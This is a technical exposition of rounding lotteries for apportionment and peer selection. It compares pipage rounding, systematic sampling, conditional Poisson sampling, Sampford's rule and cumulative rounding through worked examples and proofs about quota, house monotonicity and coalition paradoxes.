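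Suppose five groups have residues of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Groups 1 and 2 compete first, and the winner has 0.2. That winner then competes with group 3, and the winner of that round has 0.5. Adding group 4's 0.7 makes 1.2, so one of the two gets a seat and the other keeps 0.2 and competes with group 5 for the second seat. Only one of the first three groups gets to face group 4, so at most one of them can win a seat.

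Chauvet (2012) proves in *On a characterization of ordered pivotal sampling* that pipage rounding in a fixed order produces the same lottery as Jean-Claude Deville's variant of systematic sampling. Deville's method cuts the line into stretches of length one and picks one group from each, with a correction for groups that straddle a cut. It draws a new random number for each stretch instead of reusing the same one as Grimmett's method does, which makes choices in distant parts of the line much less dependent on each other.

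### Conditional Poisson sampling

Tossing a separate biased coin for each group often fills the wrong number of seats. Repeating all the tosses until exactly α groups round up corrects the number, but discarding the other results changes each group's chance of rounding up.

The 2026 paper on Sampford's rule by Aziz and colleagues gives an example with two residual seats and three groups, A, B and C, whose residues are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. A residue r has *odds* r/(1 − r), so the odds here are 9, 9 and 0.25. After conditioning, a pair's probability is proportional to the product of its members' odds, which gives the pairs AB, AC and BC weights of 81, 2.25 and 2.25. A and B therefore each round up 97.4 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, and C rounds up 5.3 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

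*Conditional Poisson sampling* corrects this by using coins whose starting probabilities produce the right chances after the conditioning. In the example, coins that come up heads 73.9, 73.9 and 26.1 percent of the time work. Their odds are about 2.83, 2.83 and 0.354, which give the three pairs weights of 8, 1 and 1, so C belongs to the chosen pair 20 percent of the time. There is usually no formula for the right starting probabilities, so a computer has to find them by successive approximation.

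Of all the lotteries with exact expected shares, this one has the most *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a lottery spreads its probability. If P(S) is the probability of rounding up the set S, the entropy is −Σ P(S) log P(S). Maximising it subject to the groups' required chances gives

log P(S) = constant + Σ λ_i, summed over the groups i in S,

with one number λ_i for each group. P(S) is therefore proportional to a product with one factor per group, just as it is for conditioned coins. A lottery of this kind adds no pattern beyond what the residues and the number of seats require.

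### Sampford's rule

In 1967 the statistician Michael Sampford found a rule that needs no search for the right coins.

1. Draw one group, with chances proportional to the residues.
2. Draw α − 1 more groups, with chances proportional to the odds r/(1 − r). The same group can come up again.
3. If all α groups are different, round them up. Otherwise discard them all and start again.

With one draw from the residues and the rest from the odds, C rounds up exactly 20 percent of the time. Using only one kind of draw gives the wrong result. If every draw used the odds, the result would be the same as with conditioned coins, and C would round up 5.3 percent of the time. If every draw used the residues, the figure would be 30.8 percent. Grimmett gives this last procedure as an example of a lottery that looks reasonable but is unfair, and advises against using any lottery without a proof.

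Write r_i for the residue of group i and w_i = r_i/(1 − r_i) for its odds. Sampford's rule selects the set S with probability proportional to

c(S) × Π w_i, where c(S) = Σ (1 − r_i),

and both the product and the sum run over the groups in S. The correction factor c(S) comes from the draw in step 1. If group i comes up in that draw, it contributes r_i instead of w_i, and r_i = (1 − r_i) × w_i. So the set's weight is the product of all its odds times 1 − r_i. Any member of S could have come up in step 1, so these terms add up to c(S).

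| Pair | Product of odds | Chance with conditioned coins | Correction factor | Corrected weight | Chance under Sampford's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 81 | 94.7% | 0.2 | 16.2 | 80% |
| A and C | 2.25 | 2.6% | 0.9 | 2.025 | 10% |
| B and C | 2.25 | 2.6% | 0.9 | 2.025 | 10% |

The correction factor is small for sets of groups with large residues, which conditioning favours too much. To see why it corrects the chances exactly, we first use the fact that all the residues add up to α, the number of groups in S, so c(S) is also the sum of the residues outside S. Now let h be any group.

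1. Take a set that contains h, and let D be its other members. Its weight is w_h, times the odds of D, times the sum of the residues outside the set.
2. Split this sum into its terms. For a group g outside the set, the term r_g equals (1 − r_g) × w_g.
3. Apart from the factor w_h, the term for g is therefore (1 − r_g) times the odds of D and g together. This is exactly what g contributes to the weight of the set in which g replaces h.
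4. Going through all the sets that contain h produces every contribution to every set without h exactly once.

The sets with h therefore have w_h times the total weight of the sets without it, so the odds of rounding up h are w_h and the probability of rounding it up is r_h. In the example, the pairs with C have a total weight of 4.05 and the pair without C has 16.2, a ratio of 0.25.

With three groups and two residual seats, any lottery with exact expected shares would produce the same 80, 10 and 10 percent, because two groups win together exactly when the third doesn't. The lotteries can differ only when there are at least four groups.

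### Five lotteries on the same shares

The five lotteries give the following results for four groups that each have a residue of 0.5, with two residual seats to fill. Systematic sampling and pipage rounding take the groups in numerical order, and AllocationFromShares breaks ties in that order.

| Lottery | Possible pairs | Groups 1 and 2 both round up | Groups 1 and 3 both round up |
|---|---|---|---|
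| AllocationFromShares | {1,2} or {3,4}, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 0 |
| Systematic sampling | {1,3} or {2,4}, 1/2 each | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pipage rounding | {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} or {2,4}, 1/4 each | 0 | 1/4 |
| Conditional Poisson | All six pairs, 1/6 each | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Sampford's rule | All six pairs, 1/6 each | 1/6 | 1/6 |

With independent coin flips, both groups in any given pair would be rounded up a quarter of the time. Any lottery with a fixed number of seats must average less than this across pairs, because a seat that goes to one group is no longer available to the others. Conditional Poisson sampling and Sampford's rule lower the probability equally for every pair. AllocationFromShares instead makes groups 1 and 2 win or lose together, and systematic sampling does the same with groups 1 and 3.

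The example with five groups shows that conditional Poisson sampling and Sampford's rule are different lotteries, though they nearly agree here. Groups 1 and 2 both have a residue of 0.1, and the others have 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The table gives each pair's chance in percent.

| Pair | AllocationFromShares | Systematic | Pipage | Conditional Poisson | Sampford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
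| 1 and 3 (same for 2 and 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 4 (same for 2 and 4) | 0 | 10 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 5 (same for 2 and 5) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 and 5 | 20 | 30 | 18 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| 4 and 5 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 51.9 |

If each group were rounded independently, groups 1 and 2 would both round up 1 percent of the time. With AllocationFromShares, this happens 10 percent of the time, because it starts by rounding up the groups with the smallest residues together.

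Under pipage rounding, conditional Poisson sampling and Sampford's rule, two groups never round up together more often than they would with independent coin flips. These methods also have a stronger property called *negative association*, which means that when one set of groups does well, a separate set can be expected to do the same or worse. Jonasson (2013), in *The BK inequality for pivotal sampling a.k.a. the Srinivasan sampling process*, remarks that this is a strong form of dependence for a procedure as simple as pipage rounding. Brändén and Jonasson (2012), in *Negative dependence in sampling*, prove negative association for Sampford's rule, and *Extremal negative dependence and the strongly Rayleigh property* (2025) contains a proof for the lottery with maximum entropy.

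Negative association limits the chance that a coalition of groups wins far more seats than expected. For example, if twenty groups each have a residue of 0.5 and there are ten residual seats, any ten groups together win five of those seats on average.

- Under AllocationFromShares, groups 1 to 10 get either all ten seats or none.
- Under systematic sampling, the same happens to the ten odd-numbered groups.
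- Under pipage rounding, groups 1 to 10 always get exactly five. The odd-numbered groups do as well as ten independent coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 1.6 seats.
- Under conditional Poisson sampling and Sampford's rule, the standard deviation is 1.1 seats for any ten groups.

Shuffling the groups first, as Grimmett does, removes the pattern in this case because the residues are all equal. Systematic sampling then gives every set of ten groups the same chance. AllocationFromShares cannot shuffle groups with different residues because it only works if they are in order of residue. A small change in the residues can therefore greatly change how often two groups round up together. If four groups have residues of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, groups 1 and 2 round up together 49 percent of the time. If group 1 rises to 0.51 and group 4 falls to 0.49, groups 1 and 2 round up together only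 1 percent of the time.

Conditional Poisson sampling and Sampford's rule do not depend on the order. They also have *full support*, which means that every allocation that satisfies quota has some chance of being chosen. With many groups, however, there are too many possible outcomes to publish a complete list. For a small peer selection where people care only about their own place, AllocationFromShares or systematic sampling in a published order is easier to explain and check. If it matters which groups win together, Sampford's rule seems the better default.

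### When the order is useful

In some applications the order of the list is informative, and shuffling would discard that information. According to Chauvet, the French census sorts some of the addresses in each large town by their number of dwellings before drawing a sample, so that the sample includes both larger and smaller buildings. Chauvet finds that a good order improves the results of pipage rounding and a bad one does little harm. Systematic sampling is riskier because, if large and small buildings alternated on the list, a single random shift could select only the large ones.

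Pipage rounding keeps every running total within quota. After the first few groups have competed, at most one of them is still unsettled, so the number of them that round up is their total residue rounded down or up. But this holds only for totals that begin at the start of the list. In the example with four groups, groups 2 and 3 have residues that add up to 1. Systematic sampling always gives them exactly one extra seat between them, but pipage rounding can give them two or none.

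In October 2026, Avramidis and colleagues proved that systematic sampling is the only lottery with exact expected shares that keeps every run of neighbours within quota. Suppose the first two candidates on a list deserve 1.3 seats in total and the first five deserve 3.8. The third, fourth and fifth candidates together deserve 2.5, so they must get at least two. If the first two candidates both win, the first five must then win at least four seats, so 3.8 rounds up whenever 1.3 does. A similar argument shows that a running total can round up only if all those with larger fractional parts do too. A single cutoff therefore determines each outcome, and the expected shares determine how often each cutoff occurs.

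They use this to elect committees when the candidates have a natural order, such as left to right. Each candidate has a chance of winning instead of a share, and the chances add up to the number of seats. Suppose every voter approves of a run of neighbouring candidates. If the chances of a voter's approved candidates add up to 2.7, at least two of them win in every draw.

This also protects groups of voters. A committee is *core stable* if no group of voters could use its proportional part of the seats to elect candidates that all its members prefer. The same definition applies to a list of chances. Avramidis and colleagues show that if the chances are core stable, every committee that systematic sampling can draw from them is also core stable. If a group could do better than the drawn committee, each member would get at least one more approved winner. For example, a member who expected 2.7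 and got two would get at least three. Every member would then get more than they expected from the original chances, so those chances would not have been core stable.

The guarantee is weaker if voters like some candidates more than others. As long as each voter's liking rises to a peak along the order and then falls, the drawn committee is core stable *up to one candidate*, which means that each group has a member whom one additional winner would satisfy. Some such concession is unavoidable. Suppose two voters fill two seats. Each values their own favourite at 1 and the other voter's favourite at 0, and both value a compromise candidate at 0.6. Each voter is entitled to one seat, so only the committee of the two favourites fully respects both claims, and it gives each voter 1. But if the compromise candidate always won and a coin toss chose between the favourites for the other seat, each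 voter would expect 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

Nested groups raise a similar problem. *On Multi-Level Apportionment* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Wijaya, 2025) considers seats that go first to cities and then to districts within them. In one of its examples, six seats are divided between two cities with two equal districts each, so each district deserves 1.5 seats and each city three. Giving two seats to each district in one city and one to each district in the other satisfies quota for the districts, but the cities get four and two seats instead of three each.

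In the earlier example with four residues of 0.5, if groups 1 and 2 form one city and groups 3 and 4 form the other, AllocationFromShares violates the cities' quota in every draw. Conditional Poisson sampling and Sampford's rule violate it in a third of draws, while systematic sampling and pipage rounding never do.

Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that, for any number of levels, some allocation satisfies quota at every level. In this allocation, each unit stays within quota relative to the whole house and relative to the seats that each larger unit containing it actually received. Their result is deterministic and doesn't provide exact expected shares.

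Systematic sampling gives exact expected shares and part of the quota guarantee. If each city's districts are next to each other on the line, cities and districts all stay within quota relative to the whole house, but a district can still miss its quota of its city's seats. Suppose a city deserves 2.4 seats and its districts deserve 0.4, 1.6 and 0.4, in that order. If the city gets three seats, each district gets one, although the middle district has two thirds of the city's population and so deserves exactly two.

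## Adding seats without taking one away

After announcing its winners, a funder may find the money for one more grant. If it runs ExactDollarPartition again with k + 1 seats, the new draw may drop somebody who won the first time. House monotonicity should prevent this, but for a lottery it can mean two different things:

- A lottery is house monotone *in expectation* if adding a seat never lowers anyone's chance of winning.
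- It is house monotone *in every draw* if adding a seat never removes a winner from the result.

Every rounding lottery is house monotone in expectation, as Aziz notes in his survey. A group that holds a fraction x_j of the points has a share of k × x_j, which grows with k, so its members' chances cannot fall.

In 2019, Aziz and colleagues proved that ExactDollarPartition is *committee monotonic*. They define this to mean that everyone who wins with k seats also wins with k + 1, but for mechanisms that use chance, their definitions refer to probabilities. Their proof therefore shows only that adding a seat doesn't lower anyone's probability of winning, and doesn't guarantee that the same people keep winning in every draw. They argue that a group's number of winners rises because its share rises, which is true only on average.

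### Winners who cannot all stay

An example by Gölz and colleagues shows how much the two properties differ. In it, four groups have populations of 1, 2, 1 and 2, or points in those proportions.

| Group | Share of two seats | Share of three seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1 |

Suppose a lottery gives the first two seats to groups 1 and 3. With three seats, quota requires exactly one seat each for groups 2 and 4, which leaves only one seat for groups 1 and 3, so one of them must lose its seat. Gölz and colleagues call such an allocation *toxic* because it satisfies quota but cannot be extended to larger houses without violating quota or taking a seat away.

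AllocationFromShares picks this toxic allocation a third of the time. Groups 1 and 3 have the smallest residues, so they form the first window. The lowest group's need and the highest group's slack are both 1/3, so the allocation gets probability 1/3. Groups 2 and 4 win together in the remaining two thirds of draws. This calculation is not in either paper. No other rounding lottery could pick the toxic allocation more often, since group 1 may win only a third of the time.

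Gölz and colleagues use the example against Grimmett's method. If the groups are in numerical order, that method also picks groups 1 and 3 with probability 1/3. Shuffling the order first lowers the probability to 1/9. Sampford's rule picks them with probability 1/21, and it can never rule out a toxic allocation because it has full support.

### Right allocations in the wrong proportions

Avoiding toxic allocations isn't enough. In a second example by Gölz and colleagues, the populations are 45, 25, 15 and 15, and there are three seats, so the shares are 1.35, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.45. Consider this lottery:

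| Allocation | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 35% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 20% |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 20% |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 25% |

The expected shares are exact, and each of the four allocations can keep growing indefinitely without violating quota or taking a seat away. The problem arises when the fourth seat is added, which changes the shares to 1.8, 1, 0.6 and 0.6.

1. Group 2 must now have exactly one seat.
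2. In the last allocation it has none, so the fourth seat has to go to group 2. Group 1 stays at one seat.
3. Group 1 therefore has only one seat at least 25 percent of the time. Quota limits it to two seats otherwise, so its average is at most 1.75.
4. Its share is 1.8.

To leave room for group 1, the lottery for three seats would have had to give a probability of at least 5 percent to allocations in which group 1 has two seats and group 2 has none. The three-seat problem alone gives no reason to choose this number. An organiser who builds the lottery one seat at a time would have to foresee how every choice affects all larger houses.

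In the 1970s, Balinski and Young, and independently the mathematician Jonathan Still, described which allocations are not toxic. Gölz and colleagues report that they found no way to use that description to build a lottery with exact expected shares.

### Drawing a whole sequence

No group loses a seat as the house grows if a lottery draws the entire order in which groups receive seats before the number of seats is known. A house of k seats uses the first k entries, so a larger house keeps every seat assigned in a smaller one. The difficulty is choosing the probabilities of the different orders so that every house size satisfies quota and gives each group its exact share in expectation.

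For populations of 1, 2, 1 and 2, a suitable lottery is easy to find by hand. A coin toss chooses between groups 1 and 3. The first three seats go to the chosen group and groups 2 and 4, in random order. The next three go to the group that lost the toss and groups 2 and 4, again in random order. After six seats, each group has as many seats as its population, and the pattern can repeat.

Group 1 gets the first seat with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, which is its fraction of the population, and the same holds for each of the six seats. Groups 1 and 3 never win the first two seats together.

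Most populations have no such pattern. Drawing each seat separately, with each group's chance equal to its fraction of the population, is house monotone and keeps the expected shares exact. But as in the Dollar Partition Raffle, one group could win every seat. To prevent this, the draws must depend on one another, so that a group that wins seats early waits longer for its next one.

### Rounding the edges of a graph

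Gölz and colleagues build this dependence with a technique from computer science, *dependent rounding* on a *bipartite graph*. A bipartite graph has two sets of nodes, and every edge joins a node in one set to a node in the other. In one of their applications, lecturers form one set and courses the other. Each edge has a weight between 0 and 1, which says how often that lecturer should teach that course. Dependent rounding decides which edges to keep. It was developed by Gandhi and co-authors and works as follows:

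1. Find a closed loop of edges whose weights are strictly between 0 and 1. If there is no loop, take a path of such edges that is as long as possible.
2. Label the edges along it odd and even in turn.
3. Let a be the most by which all the odd weights can rise, and the even ones fall, before some weight reaches 0 or 1. Let b be the most by which they can move the other way.
4. With probability b/(a + b), raise the odd weights and lower the even ones by a. Otherwise, lower the odd weights and raise the even ones by b.
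5. Repeat until every weight is 0 or 1, and keep the edges with weight 1.

As in pipage rounding, the rises and falls cancel out on average, so each edge survives with a probability equal to its original weight.

Each node also keeps a number of edges equal to its total weight, rounded down or up. If the total is a whole number, the node keeps exactly that many. This is because where a loop or path passes through a node, one edge's weight rises and the other's falls by the same amount, so the node's total stays the same. The total can change only at the end of a path, where the node has just one undecided edge left.

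Suppose two lecturers share two courses and all four edges have weight 0.5. The edges form a loop, so one coin toss rounds all four. Each lecturer gets exactly one course, and each course gets exactly one lecturer. Pipage rounding of a list of groups is the special case where all the edges meet at one node.

### Linking one seat to the next

*Cumulative rounding* makes a copy of the graph for each seat and then links the copies. The version below slightly simplifies the construction by Gölz and colleagues for seats that arrive one at a time.

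Each seat has its own node. An edge joins it to an account for each group, with a weight equal to the group's fraction of the population. These weights add up to one, so the seat goes to exactly one group. Each account has two more edges:

- The *carried* edge survives if the group was already above its rounded-down share before this seat. Its weight is the residue of the group's share at the previous house size.
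- The *level* edge survives if the group is at its rounded-down share after this seat. Its weight is one minus the residue at the new house size.

A linking node joins the level edge of one seat to the carried edge of the next. The two edges' weights add up to one, so the rounding keeps exactly one of them. This passes the group's position on to the next copy of the graph.

For group 2 in the example with populations of 1, 2, 1 and 2, the weights are:

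| Seat | Carried edge | Edge to the seat | Level edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the level edge has weight 1, so it always survives. The account must keep two edges, so exactly one of the other two also survives. This means group 2 either already has its seat or gets the third one, as quota requires now that group 2's share has reached one.

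The totals are always whole numbers. Write s for the group's share before a seat and s′ for its share afterwards. The edge to the seat has weight s′ − s, so the three weights add up to

(s − ⌊s⌋) + (s′ − s) + 1 − (s′ − ⌊s′⌋) = 1 + ⌊s′⌋ − ⌊s⌋.

Dependent rounding keeps exactly this number of edges. Let c, g and v each be 1 if the carried edge, the edge to the seat and the level edge survive, and 0 if not. Before the seat, the group has ⌊s⌋ + c seats. Afterwards it has

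⌊s⌋ + c + g = ⌊s′⌋ + 1 − v.

The group therefore gets its new share rounded down if the level edge survives, and one more seat if it doesn't. When the new share is a whole number, the level edge has weight 1 and always survives, so the group gets exactly its share. Quota therefore holds at every house size. Each group's expected number of seats equals its share because each edge to a seat survives with the right probability.

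### What the theorem guarantees

The general theorem covers any bipartite graph over T rounds, and the weights may differ from round to round. Gölz and colleagues prove that cumulative rounding has four properties:

- In each round, every edge survives with a probability equal to its weight.
- In each round, every node keeps a number of edges equal to its total weight, rounded down or up.
- The same is true of every node's running total from the first round to any later one.
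- Within a round, a set of edges at the same node is no more likely to survive together, or to disappear together, than if the edges were independent.

The running time is O(T² × (|A| + |B|) × |E|), where A and B are the two sets of nodes and E is the set of edges. For apportionment with ℓ groups and up to h seats, this is O(h²ℓ²).

A lottery that works for every house size needs as many rounds as there are people. When the number of seats equals the total population P, each group's share is its population, so all the shares are whole and the sequence can start again. For the United States, P² is about 10^17, so Gölz and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on the house size. With 50 states (ℓ) and at most 435 seats (h), h²ℓ² is about 470 million, which a computer can handle. Another option is to set up the full graph but stop rounding once the seats needed now are settled, and resume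 if the house grows.

Under the theorem, every group has a positive chance of receiving each seat in the sequence. So even the smallest group could receive the first seat, or the tenth, under some deterministic method that satisfies quota and never takes a seat away.

Cumulative rounding can replace AllocationFromShares inside ExactDollarPartition. It is a rounding lottery, so the mechanism remains strategyproof for each k. The funder with the extra grant could then award it to the next person in the sequence without changing the earlier winners. Reviewers can't influence their chance of being next either. Because adding a seat never removes a winner, that chance equals their chance of winning with k + 1 seats minus their chance with k, and neither depends on their own review. However, cumulative rounding is more complicated. Organisers can print the short list from AllocationFromShares on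 one page, but cumulative rounding uses a graph with several nodes per group and seat, which few applicants will want to check.

### All the lotteries that work

Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment*, found a shorter route to the same result, which also describes every other lottery that achieves it. Let x(i, t) be the part of seat t that goes to group i. For every seat t, they require

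Σ x(i, t) = 1, summed over the groups i,

and for every group i and seat t,

⌊t × p_i/P⌋ ≤ x(i, 1) + … + x(i, t) ≤ ⌈t × p_i/P⌉,

with no x(i, t) below zero. If all the x(i, t) are whole numbers, each seat goes to one group and every running total satisfies quota. The whole-number solutions are therefore exactly the sequences that one would want to draw from.

These conditions describe a flow through a network. One unit enters for each seat and moves to one of the groups, where it joins the units that arrived earlier. For each group, an edge from one seat to the next carries the group's running total, and the two quota bounds are the edge's lower and upper limits.

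In such a network, every fractional solution is a weighted average of whole-number solutions. One fractional solution splits every seat in proportion to population, so that x(i, t) = p_i/P. Its running totals equal the shares, so they always lie between the shares rounded down and the shares rounded up. We can write this solution as a weighted average of whole-number sequences and draw one sequence at random, using the weights as probabilities. This lottery has all three properties.

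Conversely, Cembrano and colleagues prove that, for house sizes up to the population, every lottery with quota, exact expected shares and house monotonicity in every draw arises in this way. There can be many such lotteries. With populations of 1, 2, 1 and 2, there are 72 suitable sequences for six seats, and the lottery with the coin toss makes them all equally likely. A lottery over only six sequences, each with probability 1/6, would also work.

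An organiser can use this freedom to add more requirements, as long as they fit into the network. Cembrano and colleagues leave open which requirements would be worth adding.

Their description also shows how far ahead one has to look to avoid toxic allocations. For a house of at least two seats, it is enough to consider P/p_i more seats, rounded up, where P is the total population and p_i is the smallest state's population. If the weakest group in a peer selection has a tenth of the points, that means ten more seats. With one huge state and several tiny ones, the number can grow in proportion to the total population.

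### Population monotonicity in every draw

A lottery can't also guarantee population monotonicity in every draw, because it would have to pick among deterministic methods with all the required properties, and the impossibility results show that there are none. Varshney (2026) draws this conclusion for four states when the house size may change, in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*. Guarantees that are approximate, or that hold only on average, remain possible.

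Gölz and colleagues present a method that gives up quota instead. It assigns each state a random series of arrival times, which are more frequent for states with more people. Each of the first h arrivals across all states gives its state one of the h seats. A state's arrivals come earlier if it grows and later if it shrinks, so a seat never passes from a growing state to a shrinking one. Each state's expected number of seats equals its exact share. But for any one census, the results have the same distribution as drawing each seat separately, so New York, with a share of 26.56, would typically end up about five seats above or below it.

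Cembrano and colleagues' lottery satisfies quota, exact expected shares and population monotonicity, but it lets the total number of seats vary. For 50 states and a target of 435 seats, the total has at least an 80 percent chance of being within seven seats of the target, and a 95 percent chance of being within nine. A parliament might accept that variation, but a funder with a fixed budget would have the same objection to it as to Dollar Partition.

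### Selecting again every year

The running totals in cumulative rounding can count either seats in a growing house or the seats a group receives over several years. A body that rounds the same shares with a fresh lottery every year gives each group the right average, but some groups will be unlucky for a long time.

Aziz and colleagues proposed in 2019 to drop the repeated lottery and use each allocation on the short list from AllocationFromShares in proportion to its probability. In the example with shares of 1.1, 2.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 1.8, the allocations have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Over ten years, the body would use them once, once, twice and six times, and every group would receive exactly its total share.

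What happens within the ten years depends on the order. If the body used the most frequent allocation six times in a row, group 3 would get six seats instead of the 7.8 it deserves. A better order exists:

| Years | Groups rounded up |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 10 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 and 9 | 3 and 5 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | 1 and 2 |

This keeps every running total within quota, but Aziz and colleagues give no rule for finding such an order. The cycle can also be very long. In the eight-person example, the residues to three decimals are 0.220, 0.218, 0.017 and 0.545, so a body that selected once a year would need a thousand years to complete the cycle.

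Cumulative rounding, which Gölz and colleagues prefer for this purpose, keeps each group's total seats less than one away from its accumulated share after every year, whatever the fractions.

Their main example is a proposal for the European Commission, which has one commissioner from each of the 27 member states. The political scientists Hubertus Buchstein and Michael Hein suggested reducing it to 15 members and choosing the states every five years by a weighted lottery. They expected luck to even out over time. A later simulation by Buchstein and co-authors found that it would take 30 lotteries, or 150 years, to reach a 99 percent probability that every state had sent at least one commissioner. The states' chances also did not match their weights.

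With cumulative rounding, each state's chance of a seat would match its weight, and its wait for one would have a firm limit. The smallest states have a chance of about 0.187 per lottery, so over any eleven lotteries they are due 11 × 0.187 = 2.06 seats. A state's running total may be almost one seat ahead at the start and almost one behind at the end, which reduces the 2.06 by less than two and so leaves at least one whole seat. Every state would therefore send a commissioner at least once in 55 years. With independent lotteries, one of the smallest states would miss eleven in a row about 10 percent of the time.

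Under the proposal, the largest states would have probabilities above one, so the EU would have to appoint more commissioners, let a state send more than one commissioner, or change the weights.

Lecturers form one side of the graph and courses form the other. If a course has a total weight of 0.5 per semester, cumulative rounding schedules it exactly once in each academic year. A lecturer with a weight of 1.5 per semester teaches two courses in one semester and one in the other.

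### When next year's shares are unknown

Cumulative rounding needs all the weights in advance. Population forecasts might be good enough for the European Commission, but nobody can forecast votes or reviews decades ahead. In *Online Proportional Apportionment*, Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2025) ask what is possible if each round's shares become known only when the seats are due. They require each group to get its share rounded down or up in every round. They also want *global quota*, which means that a group's total seats so far must equal the sum of its shares so far, rounded down or up.

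If the shares of all rounds are known from the start, a lottery can combine global quota with exact expected shares for any number of groups. If they aren't, this is possible only with up to three groups. An example with four groups and one seat per round, which Cembrano and colleagues credit to Gölz and co-authors, shows why:

1. In the first round, every group has a share of 1/4. Call the winner group 1.
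2. In the second, the other three have shares of 1/3 each. Call the winner group 2.
3. In the third, groups 3 and 4 have shares of 1/2 each, and only one of them can win.

The loser has accumulated 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 13/12 of a seat but has received nothing. With foresight, the body could have given the first seat to group 3. A lottery doesn't help, because whatever it draws in the first two rounds, the later shares may cause the violation.

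Without foresight, the best deterministic method is greedy. It gives the seats in each round to the eligible groups that are furthest behind. Cembrano and colleagues prove that this keeps every group within (n − 1)/2 seats of its accumulated share, where n is the number of groups. No deterministic method without foresight can guarantee a smaller limit.

The proof that the limit can't be improved has pairs of groups compete for a seat. Three groups start level. Two of them compete with shares of 1/2 each, which leaves the winner half a seat ahead and the loser half a seat behind. The winner then competes with the third group, with shares of 3/4 and 1/4 respectively, and whichever group wins is 3/4 of a seat ahead. Further rounds push some group's deviation as close to one seat as desired, and with more groups the deviation grows larger still.

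With ten groups, the limit is 4.5 seats. It is this high because a group can't receive a seat in a round where it has no share, even if it is far behind. In a related problem about refilling leaky buckets, where any bucket may be refilled, the corresponding figure for ten buckets is about 1.9.

A lottery is easy with two groups. Grimmett's marks on a line determine when the first group gets the seat, and the second group gets it the rest of the time. With three groups, the lottery requires a record of everything that has happened. Cembrano and colleagues give an example with one seat per round, where the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one round and 0, 0.8 and 0.2 in the next.

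| Winner of the first seat | Probability | Who can get the second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | Only group 2, which has accumulated 1.1 seats and has none |
| Group 2 | 30% | Group 2 or group 3 |
| Group 3 | 10% | Only group 2, for the same reason |

Group 3 must win the second seat 20 percent of the time overall, but it can win it only if group 2 won the first. In that case, group 3 must win the second seat with probability 2/3. Their method finds such probabilities by solving a new flow problem in every round.

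This correction for past luck would undermine peer selection. Reviewers know who won last year, so their incentives depend on their chances given that result. In the table, once group 2 has won the first seat, members of group 3 know that their group's chance is 2/3, although its share is only 0.2. Given the past results, the rule is an ordinary lottery over this year's shares. With three or more groups, such a lottery is strategyproof only if each group's average number of seats equals its current share, so it cannot compensate any group for last year's result. None of these papers draws this conclusion, but it follows from the argument about a single round for rules that use only the groups' shares and past results. A body that repeats peer selection every year therefore has to choose between evening out luck over time and giving reviewers no reason to be strategic. States and parties don't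 review one another, so evening out their luck doesn't create this problem.

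## How a lottery should respond when a coalition gains support

Exact expected shares ensure that a coalition of parties that gains votes also gains seats on average, but not that it becomes more likely to win a majority. Correa and colleagues give an example in which a coalition loses votes, yet its chance of a majority under Grimmett's method rises from zero to 10 percent.

### A majority gained by losing votes

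In the example, an island has 1,100 voters, six parties and eleven seats, so 100 votes are worth one seat. Between two elections, 60 supporters of party 5 switch to the right: 20 to party 2, 30 to party 4 and 10 to party 6.

| Party | Side | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Right | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Left | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | Right | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | Left | 0.7 | 0.1 |
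| 6 | Right | 2.8 | 2.9 |

In both elections, rounding down gives the left three seats and the right five, which leaves three residual seats. A majority requires six seats, so the left needs all three.

Under Grimmett's method, the left therefore wins a majority only if each left-wing party's interval contains one of the marks u, u + 1 and u + 2. Before the switch, party 1's interval runs from 0 to 0.1 and party 3's from 0.8 to 0.9. No value of u puts a mark in both, so the right always has a majority. After the switch, the residues alternate between 0.1 and 0.9, and the left's three intervals begin at 0, 1 and 2. If u is below 0.1, every left-wing party gets an extra seat and the left wins a majority.

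The left's average number of seats falls from 3.9 to 3.3. But if the 60 voters care only about which side governs, they do better by voting for their opponents.

Shuffling the parties first, as Grimmett recommends, reduces the paradox but doesn't remove it. In the first election, no order lets all three left-wing parties round up. In the second, they can if small and large residues alternate, which happens in a tenth of all orders. The left's chance of a majority therefore rises from zero to 1 percent.

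AllocationFromShares does as badly as Grimmett's method in numerical order. It begins by rounding up the parties with the smallest residues, which before the switch are parties 1, 3 and 4. That allocation gets probability 0.1, which is all that parties 1 and 3 need, so neither of them ever rounds up together with party 5. After the switch, the three smallest residues belong to parties 1, 3 and 5, and these round up together with probability 0.1. (This calculation is not in any of the papers on these lotteries.)

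The table compares the lotteries. The first row comes from Correa and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the definitions of the lotteries.

| Lottery | Chance of a left-wing majority before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grimmett's method, numerical order | 0 | 10% |
| Grimmett's method, random order | 0 | 1% |
| AllocationFromShares | 0 | 10% |
| Pipage rounding, numerical order | 0 | 0.1% |
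| Conditional Poisson sampling | 0.11% | 0.006% |
| Sampford's rule | 0.10% | 0.001% |

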